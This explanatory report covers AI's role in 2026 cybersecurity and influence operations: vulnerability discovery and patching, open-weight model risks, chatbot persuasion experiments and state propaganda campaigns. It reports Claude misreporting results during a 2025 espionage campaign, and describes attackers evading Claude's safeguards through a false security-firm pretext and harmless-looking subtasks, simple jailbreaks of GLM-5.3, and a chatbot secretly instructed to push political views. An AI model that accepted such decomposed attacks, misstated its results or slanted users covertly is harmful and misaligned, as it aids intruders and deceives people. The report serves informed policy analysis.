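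The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which attackers know about before the software's maker does, so no fix exists. A state that finds one can report it to the maker or keep it secret and use it to spy. Keeping it secret leaves the state's own hospitals and ministries exposed to anyone else who finds or steals it. The US National Security Agency built an attack tool around a flaw in Windows. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen tool in April. In May, 59 days after the fix was released, the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to lock computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for the worm.

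### Finding, exploiting and repairing

All three jobs used to depend on a small number of specialists, who could spend months on one program. An AI model can read the whole program, suggest where it might fail, test those places and keep going overnight, so the main cost becomes compute. Exploiting a flaw means turning it into a working attack, often by combining it with other flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by the company's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks of this kind from start to finish on its own.

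Criminals have begun to do the same. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* describes an attack tool that a criminal group planned to use on a large scale. The headline says Google stopped the attack, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that finding the tool may have prevented it.

AI models can also write patches for software flaws, but a patch protects nobody until people install it. Someone first has to confirm that the flaw is real and check that the patch doesn't break anything. Then every organisation that runs the software has to update its machines, and a power station can't restart its control system whenever a patch arrives. AI has reduced the work of finding flaws and writing patches much more than the work of checking and installing them.

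A patch can also help attackers. They can compare the software before and after the update to work out the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Google's threat researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI for this than to look for zero-days, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

### Why patching speed decides who gains

Defenders have some lasting advantages. A software company has the source code, can scan it before release, and can protect every customer with one fix. If AI leads attackers and defenders to the same flaws, each fix also removes a flaw that attackers could have used. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security business, expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once developers build AI tools into their work. But deSouza also expects a risky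 period before then. Attackers need only one usable flaw, and old software will stay in service for years.

After a software flaw is disclosed, an organisation is exposed from the day attackers have a working attack until the day it installs the patch. In early 2026 an AI agent from the firm Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven. Tenable (2026), summarising a report by the telecoms company Verizon, gives a median time to patch of 43 days, up from 32. A BeyondTrust customer that took 43 days would have been exposed for 39 of them, even though defenders had found the flaw first.

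The exposure would have lasted only four days longer if attackers had needed no time at all, and the customer could have avoided it entirely by patching in three days. In cases like this one, faster attacks can't add much to the damage, but faster patching could prevent nearly all of it.

Defenders have more time to fix most flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Patrick Garrity (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, which is still longer than 43 days. But attackers had exploited 23 percent of the flaws in his 2026 sample on or before the day they were published, and no patching schedule helps against those. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now tells federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days.

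### The numbers for 2026

The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded security flaws for 2026 by 13 November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) compares this with a 2025 total of 48,150 from CVE.ICU, whose 2026 count was slightly lower than VulnCheck's, at 97,664. VulnCheck attributes the discovery of most of the flaws to AI-assisted searching, as *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) also reports.

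VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4 percent and describes it as stable. At that rate, the two totals would include about 670 exploited flaws in 2025 and 1,400 in 2026. VulnCheck's actual list grew less sharply because the 2025 share was higher, with 884 flaws added that year (VulnCheck, 2026).

| | 2025 | 2026, to 13 November |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | 48,150 | 100,222 |
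| Flaws added to VulnCheck's exploited list | 884 | 1,363 |
| Exploited share | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Additions to the list per day | 2.4 | 4.3 |

The number of exploited flaws therefore rose by 54 percent with almost seven weeks of the year left, even though the share fell. The list includes older flaws that attackers have only now been seen using, so the share is a ratio of two yearly counts, not the proportion of one year's flaws that were exploited. On a narrower measure, attackers had exploited only 422 of the flaws published in 2025, or about 1 percent, by the end of that year, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025*. Google's count, which is much stricter than VulnCheck's list, also rose, from 127 flaws both disclosed and exploited in all of 2025 to 141 from January to August 2026.

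In July, Garrity concluded that exploitation was not keeping pace with discovery and that the dangers of AI-assisted searching had been "overhyped". Of 1,061 flaws that he could attribute to AI, attackers had exploited 14, about the same rate as for other flaws. Later figures cast some doubt on his conclusion about the pace of exploitation. Garrity counted 495 additions to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws by the end of June. If VulnCheck kept the same rules, it added another 868 in the next four and a half months, and the daily rate more than doubled, from 2.7 to 6.4. Better detection could explain part of the increase, and the figures don't show how many of the attackers used AI. They also exclude any spying that went undetected.

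Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). It credits language models for the volume. Microsoft fixed another 1,093 in November, taking the year's total past 5,100, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A year earlier, the company was averaging about 100 a month.

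This is partly good news, since the flaws already existed. Attackers were already using only one flaw in each of the two batches. But security teams often have to test updates before installing them, and a team that treats 1,400 patches as equally urgent will take longer to reach the most urgent one. CISA asks its agencies to rank flaws by whether the affected system faces the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control the flaw would give them.

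### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows that software flaws can be found and reported much faster than they are fixed. In April, the company gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. By 2 November it had counted 37,966 possible flaws, of which 7,349 were in the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the ledger entries using Garrity's analysis. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries leaves 5,276 flaws. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of these to the software's maintainers, had yet to report 193, and had marked 217 as fixed.

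That means about 4 percent of the reported flaws have been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the numbers damning, noting that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months while Anthropic's total grew by nearly 12,000. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked this against Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had released patches for 629 flaws, whether or not they answered the report, which raises the rate to about 12 percent. Neither figure includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so both have a reason to prefer their own count, but even by the higher count about seven in eight reported flaws have no patch.

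Checking reports accounts for a large part of the delay. Anthropic says that human review limits how many findings it can report, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and dismissing false reports takes time they could spend on real ones.

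From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious software flaws 30 days after reporting them to maintainers, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old limit assumed nobody else would find the same flaw soon, but a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. The same trend makes a secret stockpile of zero-days less valuable to an intelligence agency, because a rival or the software's maker may find the same ones.

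The company will allow more time for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. It will also wait only 30 days after a patch comes out, instead of 45, before sharing full technical details. If Verizon's median of 43 days to patch applies to these products, more than half of the organisations using them will not have patched them by the time the details are shared.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

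In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and closed the accounts. The operators had got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm and dividing the attack into tasks that each looked harmless.

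Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it obtained. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People built the system that directed Claude, chose the targets and decided at a few points in each operation whether to proceed, for example from scanning a network to breaking in. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

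Critics doubted how much of this was new. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that normally let other researchers confirm that an attack happened and who was behind it. The operators relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools, which already automate a good deal. The 80 to 90 percent figure also measures the share of work done without accounting for its difficulty, and choosing a target well may matter more than running a thousand scans. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

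Anthropic could see the group's instructions to Claude, so it was well placed to know what the model did, but outsiders can't check its account of who the attackers were or how much they gained. The claim that states use AI for hacking no longer depends on this case, since Google has reported that Chinese, North Korean and Russian state groups have used it to research vulnerabilities. Mythos, announced five months after the disclosure, could do much more of the difficult work.

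### Open-weight models and national security

Governments used to measure a rival's hacking strength largely by its trained people, who take years to replace. Some of that skill is now in model weights, which a spy can steal or a company can publish. The skill is also dual-use, which makes it hard to separate from the ability to write ordinary programs. A company that chooses who gets early access to a model like Mythos also influences whose software is repaired first. For these reasons, governments have begun to treat frontier models themselves as a security matter, and some now test them.

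GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, made the question of open-weight release urgent. It built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Zhipu had published the weights by early September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude.

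Zhipu could strengthen GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, but any open-weight release carries other risks. Users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. They can also run it on their own machines, where no company sees what they ask. Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using its servers. If a group ran GLM-5.3 privately, no provider could monitor its activity or close its account.

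The first security argument for releasing a model's weights is that defenders can use the same model as attackers. A ministry can scan its own code without sending it to a foreign company, and a volunteer maintainer doesn't need an invitation to a programme like Glasswing. A supplier also can't cut them off in a dispute. Open weights therefore help most where defenders lack access to the best closed models, provided they have the hardware to run the model and enough people to install the patches.

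Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, has argued that the evidence for a ban is weak. By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3 was released, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. This is weak evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, because a month is a short time and it is seldom clear from an attack which model helped to prepare it. Anthropic's warning also has limits, because the company sells a competing closed model and tested the safeguards in simulations.

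Even if the danger is real, a US ban on American companies releasing model weights would do little to reduce it. People have already downloaded GLM-5.3, and Chinese developers would remain free to publish newer models.

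## How far AI can change people's opinions

Governments also treat AI as strategic because it may influence what people believe. A chatbot can hold a separate conversation with each of a million people, which no party or foreign ministry could pay human staff to do. In paid survey experiments, such conversations have repeatedly changed opinions substantially. In an eight-week field experiment published in November 2026, a chatbot that argued covertly during everyday use had about a tenth of the effect of a single open attempt to persuade.

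### Measuring a change of opinion

In most of these experiments, people rate how strongly they agree with a political statement, talk to a chatbot and then rate the statement again. Chance decides who gets a chatbot with instructions to persuade and who goes into a control group, which has no such conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups at the end:

*Effect = average opinion of the treated group − average opinion of the control group*

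The control group is necessary because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice, and the news can move everyone's opinion at once.

Suppose the treated group ends at 58 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the control group at 50. The effect is 8 points, but that doesn't mean 8 percent of people changed sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 28 still disagrees. Researchers who use other scales often convert their results into standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is roughly a tenth of the typical distance between one person's opinion and the average.

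### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this method with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid. The table shows how much several changes added to the persuasive effect.

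| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Ten times more training compute | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Training for persuasion, open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, leading commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

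A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinion about 50% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and GPT-4o showed a similar gain. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two results may be compatible, since a small sample can easily miss a gain of three points.

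Larger models were more persuasive, but by less than many people had feared. The leading models in the study moved opinion by about 10.6 points. If the trend holds, a model with ten times the compute would move it by about 12 points, and one with a hundred times by about 14. Developers' choices in post-training made a bigger difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, though both probably used the same amount of compute in their initial training.

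Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models to persuade. Training them to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations added almost nothing. The second method used a separate reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

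That result slightly overstates what the small model can do on its own, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations with real people. Anyone copying the method would need substitutes for both GPT-4o and the conversations. The conversations are probably harder to get, since anyone can now download open-weight models stronger than GPT-4o.

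Personalisation, often the most feared technique, had very little effect. The researchers gave models each person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age and party. No method gained more than one point. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found that GPT-4's tailored messages worked no better than its general ones. A state may therefore gain little from giving a chatbot detailed files on foreign voters, at least for changing opinions.

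### Facts, and how many of them are true

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies and found that packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. When instructed to do this, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

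The claims also became less accurate. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 62 percent of that model's claims as accurate when they told it to use facts, and 78 percent when they gave it other instructions. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model with a quota of facts will "run out of good ones". False claims seem to be a by-product, since a model explicitly told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

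The researchers estimate that combining the most effective model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. One month after an ordinary conversation with GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of the initial change in opinion.

Results from newer models complicate the finding about facts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In its first experiment, the instruction to use facts cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13 and made little difference to the effects of the three other models. A state or company therefore can't assume a technique that works with one model will work with another.

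Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with real campaign advertising. A chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower college fees by 20 percentage points on average, and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. These figures measure changes in the share of people in favour, so they are in larger units than points on a scale of agreement. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the video lasted no more than a minute, while the typical chatbot conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the model. It is a fair guide to how each format affects people who have agreed to take part, but a campaign can also show a video to people who haven't agreed.

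### Candidates and petitions

Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to move than opinions about obscure policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested this before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Among people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate, support rose by about 2.3 points for one candidate and almost 4 for the other, on a scale of 0 to 100, but few changed how they planned to vote.

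The shift was about 10 points among the 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, according to Science News. It also reached double digits in Massachusetts on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had probably settled their view of Trump years before, which would explain the difference, though the experiments didn't test this.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare these results with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. They add that about a third of the effect in the United States remained a month later, and that arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to the journal's press release, so the experiments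 measured open persuasion.

A changed opinion matters more to a campaign if the person acts on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach raised the share who signed by 16 points, the smallest gain of the eight approaches, while a mixture of all the techniques raised it by 24.

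The extra petition signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who didn't. A campaign could therefore use chatbots to mobilise sympathisers without converting anyone. But signing a petition is free and takes a minute, so the results are weak evidence about whether a chatbot could get people to join a strike or a riot.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

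In all these experiments, researchers chose a subject and paid people to discuss it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what would happen if the company behind an everyday assistant secretly told it to promote a political view. They built a chatbot service with web search, a voice mode and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota.

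After 3,160 people had used a chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 used a version with secret instructions about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, while 1,106 used the chatbot without those instructions. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified version, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued about basic income. Both the secretly instructed chatbot and the openly persuasive one argued against the view each person had held at the start.

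Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or automation. The chatbot had secret instructions to argue for it only in such conversations, in one or two sentences and at most once in each.

Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of people taking the chatbot's side. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

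After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics story in the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, only 60 percent of the covert group had come across the subject by the end, and it appeared in just 3.4 percent of their conversations.

### Exposure or weaker persuasion

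Low exposure explains less of the small effect than one might expect. Some of the 60 percent saw only a neutral or hedged mention. Among people who completed the final survey, the share who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side was 51 percentage points higher in the covert group. Dividing the overall effect by that difference gives about 0.068 standard deviations for each person the argument reached. This assumes that the secret instructions had no effect on anyone else.

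With these figures one can estimate what would have happened if only one of the two problems had gone away:

| Strength of the argument | Reaching 51% of people | Reaching everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Brief covert mentions | 0.034 (measured) | 0.068 |
| As strong as the overt conversation | 0.18 | 0.36 (measured) |

The covert chatbot changed opinions less than the overt conversation did, mainly because its brief mentions were less persuasive. It reached about half the people and moved each of them about a fifth as much. Reaching everyone with the same mentions would have closed about a tenth of the gap. Making the mentions as persuasive as the overt conversation, without reaching anyone new, would have closed nearly half. Closing the rest would require both changes, because the two shortfalls multiply.

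Fading probably explains some of that weakness. The overt group answered the questions straight after the conversation, while someone in the covert group might have read the argument weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues separately analyzed people who had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among them, the estimated effect on those the argument reached was 0.14, twice as large but still only two-fifths of 0.36. These people were not randomly selected, so the comparison is rough. Taken at face value, it splits the tenfold gap into factors of two for exposure, two for fading, and about two and a half for the argument itself.

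The argument was shorter in a covert conversation, where the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one. Repetition didn't make up for this. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

The models could persuade much more strongly than this. In a separate test, one open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the service's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, its optional advanced one. An earlier trial on the same service suggests that secrecy wasn't the main obstacle either. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to stress its benefits for mental health. This chatbot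 moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced one. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared by nine. The subject was different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but covert persuasion seems to work considerably better when the user is already giving the subject full attention.

### Why the danger could be greater than the field result

The experiment covered one issue. A company or government that wanted to move its users to the left or right could slant answers on taxes, crime, schools and foreign policy, and small effects on each might add up. Velez and colleagues reply that slanting so many answers would be easier to detect, and that people hold firmer views on most of those subjects than on basic income. Both points are reasonable, but no experiment of this length has tested either.

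The rule that the chatbot mention the subject only lightly also limited the effect. A bolder operator could have the chatbot return to the subject, choose slanted sources for its web searches or train the model to persuade. The researchers did none of this in the basic-income experiment, though they did slant the chatbot's searches in the social-media trial. The risk of discovery limits how far an operator can go. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users noticed at once.

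Even with the restrained version, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent, but it may be a weak one, because the covert group didn't trust the service measurably less or send it noticeably fewer messages during the eight weeks. A state that runs a chatbot for political reasons might accept losing some customers anyway.

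The paid sample is harder to interpret. The participants were the few thousand who accepted out of nearly five million people invited. They knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have put them on guard. They had also used the chatbot for only four weeks before the persuasion began, and someone who has asked the same assistant about illness, money and marriage for two years may trust it more. But the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would.

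### What this means for states

A lead in model size does little to protect a country from foreign persuasion or to help it persuade others. Based on the trend in the British experiments, a rival's model with a tenth of the compute would be only 1.6 points less persuasive, and better post-training can more than make up the difference. Restricting a rival's access to chips might slow its work on weapons or hacking, but would do much less to stop it from building a persuasive chatbot.

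Attention is much scarcer. An overt chatbot is persuasive if people talk politics with it for several minutes, but outside a paid survey most have no reason to. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's count for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, when about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 0.01 percent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. People already use a popular assistant every day, but mostly for other things, so its owner can reach them about politics only in passing. A foreign government without a popular assistant has to find an audience first, which is a large part of the work in real influence operations.

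Small effects can matter in a close election. Suppose 30 percent of voters use the same assistant, half of them oppose the candidate it favours, and covert persuasion wins over 1 percent of those opponents. The candidate gains 0.15 percent of the electorate. That would have been more than enough in Florida in 2000, where a margin of 537 votes out of almost six million decided the presidency, but it is less than the margin in most national elections. The 1 percent figure comes from an issue on which people had weak opinions, and their votes are probably harder to change.

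Governments also have a fairly cheap defence against covert persuasion by a widely used assistant, because the persuasion has to appear in its answers. Auditors can put the same questions to it every week and look for a change in slant, as Velez and colleagues propose. They would need to use accounts with different political histories. The side the chatbot took in the experiment depended on what each user already believed, so an auditor with a blank account might have seen nothing unusual.

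## State influence operations that use AI

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort by a state or its proxies to shape opinion at home or abroad. Most operators have no popular chatbot of their own, so they post from fake social media accounts, run false news sites, and sometimes get their claims into the answers of other people's chatbots. AI has made this material much cheaper to produce but has helped less in getting real people to pay attention to it.

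### How an operation runs

Operators begin by collecting public posts, news and lists of followers to learn what people in the target country argue about and whom they listen to. Older software could gather this material, but a language model can also translate it, sort it by opinion and summarise it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos and send warnings. The model gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it.

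The next step is profiling, which means sorting people into groups or building files on individuals. A model can guess someone's politics and worries from posts that would take an analyst an hour to read. Profiling may be more useful for choosing whom to approach or harass than for deciding what to say, since personalisation barely made chatbots more persuasive in the British experiments.

Operators then need personas, fake people with a name, a face and a history. They use image generators to create faces that no search will trace to a real person, and language models to write months of harmless posts that make an account look established. OpenAI caught one group posing as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors.

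AI probably saves the most work in writing and translation. The same group wrote its instructions in Chinese and received comments in English. Another also requested text in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study of the Chinese companies that do this work, notes that few of their employees know foreign languages well enough, so generative AI removes a real constraint.

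Posting is harder to automate because platforms look for coordinated accounts. Operators used ChatGPT to write code that would log in to several accounts and manage their interactions, but they still had to keep the platforms from detecting those accounts.

Finally, operators measure the response. Software can count likes and replies, and a model can turn the counts into a report for the client. Finding out whether anyone's opinion changed would take a survey with a control group, and AI does little to make such surveys cheaper. A contractor paid to influence people therefore has much better figures on its activity than on its results, and has good reason to report the activity instead.

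### What GoLaxy offered and what it used

GoLaxy, or Zhongke Tianji, is a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The New York Times reported on its leaked internal documents in August 2025, and Vanderbilt University has published them in an archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson.

The company's main business was in China. By 2009 it was selling a system to detect public anger early, using the previous year's scandal over contaminated milk powder as its example. A 2016 central government directive made government units at every level responsible for responding quickly to "public opinion incidents", and police, courts, hospitals and universities began to buy such services. Many firms now compete for this work. Some also sell apps for managing human commentators, which assign tasks, distribute talking points and check who has posted. Ohlberg argues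 that GoLaxy is typical of this industry. Even small Chinese cities with little international exposure now ask their suppliers to also cover Western platforms, because criticism of local officials can start abroad.

GoLaxy's documents describe a more ambitious, automated system that would produce comments, reposts and likes through realistic personas. Goldstein and Benson say the files include profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. According to The New York Times, the files also describe campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or profiling tool, or doing any work on elections.

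Much less is known to have been used. Researchers who examined the accounts named in the files found them at an early stage of development and saw no sign yet of a sophisticated campaign. Ohlberg concludes that fully autonomous systems are still mostly in testing and that people run most of the systems sold today. GoLaxy had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money. Its complaints about these problems are probably better evidence than its promises, since a company has little reason to invent its own failures. The archive's subtitle credits GoLaxy with propaganda "at scale", which goes further than these findings.

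To avoid detection, GoLaxy stopped posting in bulk and tried to imitate ordinary users. Each persona posts from one device, with a stable internet address and a fixed time zone. A language model can write a million comments very cheaply, but each persona needs its own device or a good imitation of one.

GoLaxy has publicly listed security and military bodies among its clients. These bodies rarely disclose what they buy, so the leak does not show whether the most capable customers use this system, a better one or none.

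### Chinese accounts against data centres and tariffs

OpenAI's June 2026 report describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that it banned, both probably run from China.

The first, which the company named "Data Center Bandwagon", produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Its operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients, which fits Ohlberg's account of the industry. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips about the prices at a grid operator's capacity auctions, based on a regional newspaper's reporting. Fake accounts posted the results on X beside links to genuine news, with hashtags such as #capacityauction. The group also asked ChatGPT for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident with a large following, but the model refused.

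The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", accused the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. It asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated posters who flood a platform. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that hackers had obtained the data of ChatGPT users.

OpenAI graded the impact on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 before he joined the company. The scale runs from Category One, for posts that stay on one platform and don't spread beyond their first community, to Category Six, for operations that trigger a policy response or call for violence. In between, an operation moves up as it reaches more platforms, the mainstream press and celebrities. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in Category One because most posts drew little or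 no response. It gave the data centre campaign no category, but found no meaningful spread there either.

OpenAI depends on data centres and was a target, so it has an interest in tying criticism of data centres to Beijing. Its findings don't support that connection, because the operators were copying a complaint many Americans already had. The company also sees only operators who use its models. It reported in February that China's "cyber special operations" favour Chinese open-weight models run locally. The accounts it catches may therefore belong to the more careless operators, and a low grade for them doesn't show that every Chinese operation fails.

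### Russia and the 2026 midterms

US intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified assessment of foreign influence in October 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, told reporters that Russia was trying to damage their party and weaken confidence in the vote (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). They said that China was making more targeted efforts, that Iran and North Korea were also active, and that the agencies had found no country trying to hack election systems or change votes. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Russia was also targeting supporters of Ukraine. Both lawmakers belong to the party they say Russia is targeting, and no public version of the assessment is available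 to check. However, their account agrees with what officials told The New York Times in September, as summarised by NV. NV's article, *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), mentions new Russian operations that used AI-generated disinformation.

*Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) cites researchers who said Kremlin-backed groups were reusing tactics from earlier elections. One of these groups, Storm-1516, makes videos of fake whistleblowers. In 2024 it spread an invented accusation of sexual abuse against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

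On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video on X made a similar false accusation against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. The speaker, probably AI-generated, claimed to be a former student of Talarico's. The man whose identity the video used said he wasn't in it, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). The analysis company Graphika and other researchers traced the video to Storm-1516. The video had more than 850,000 views within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

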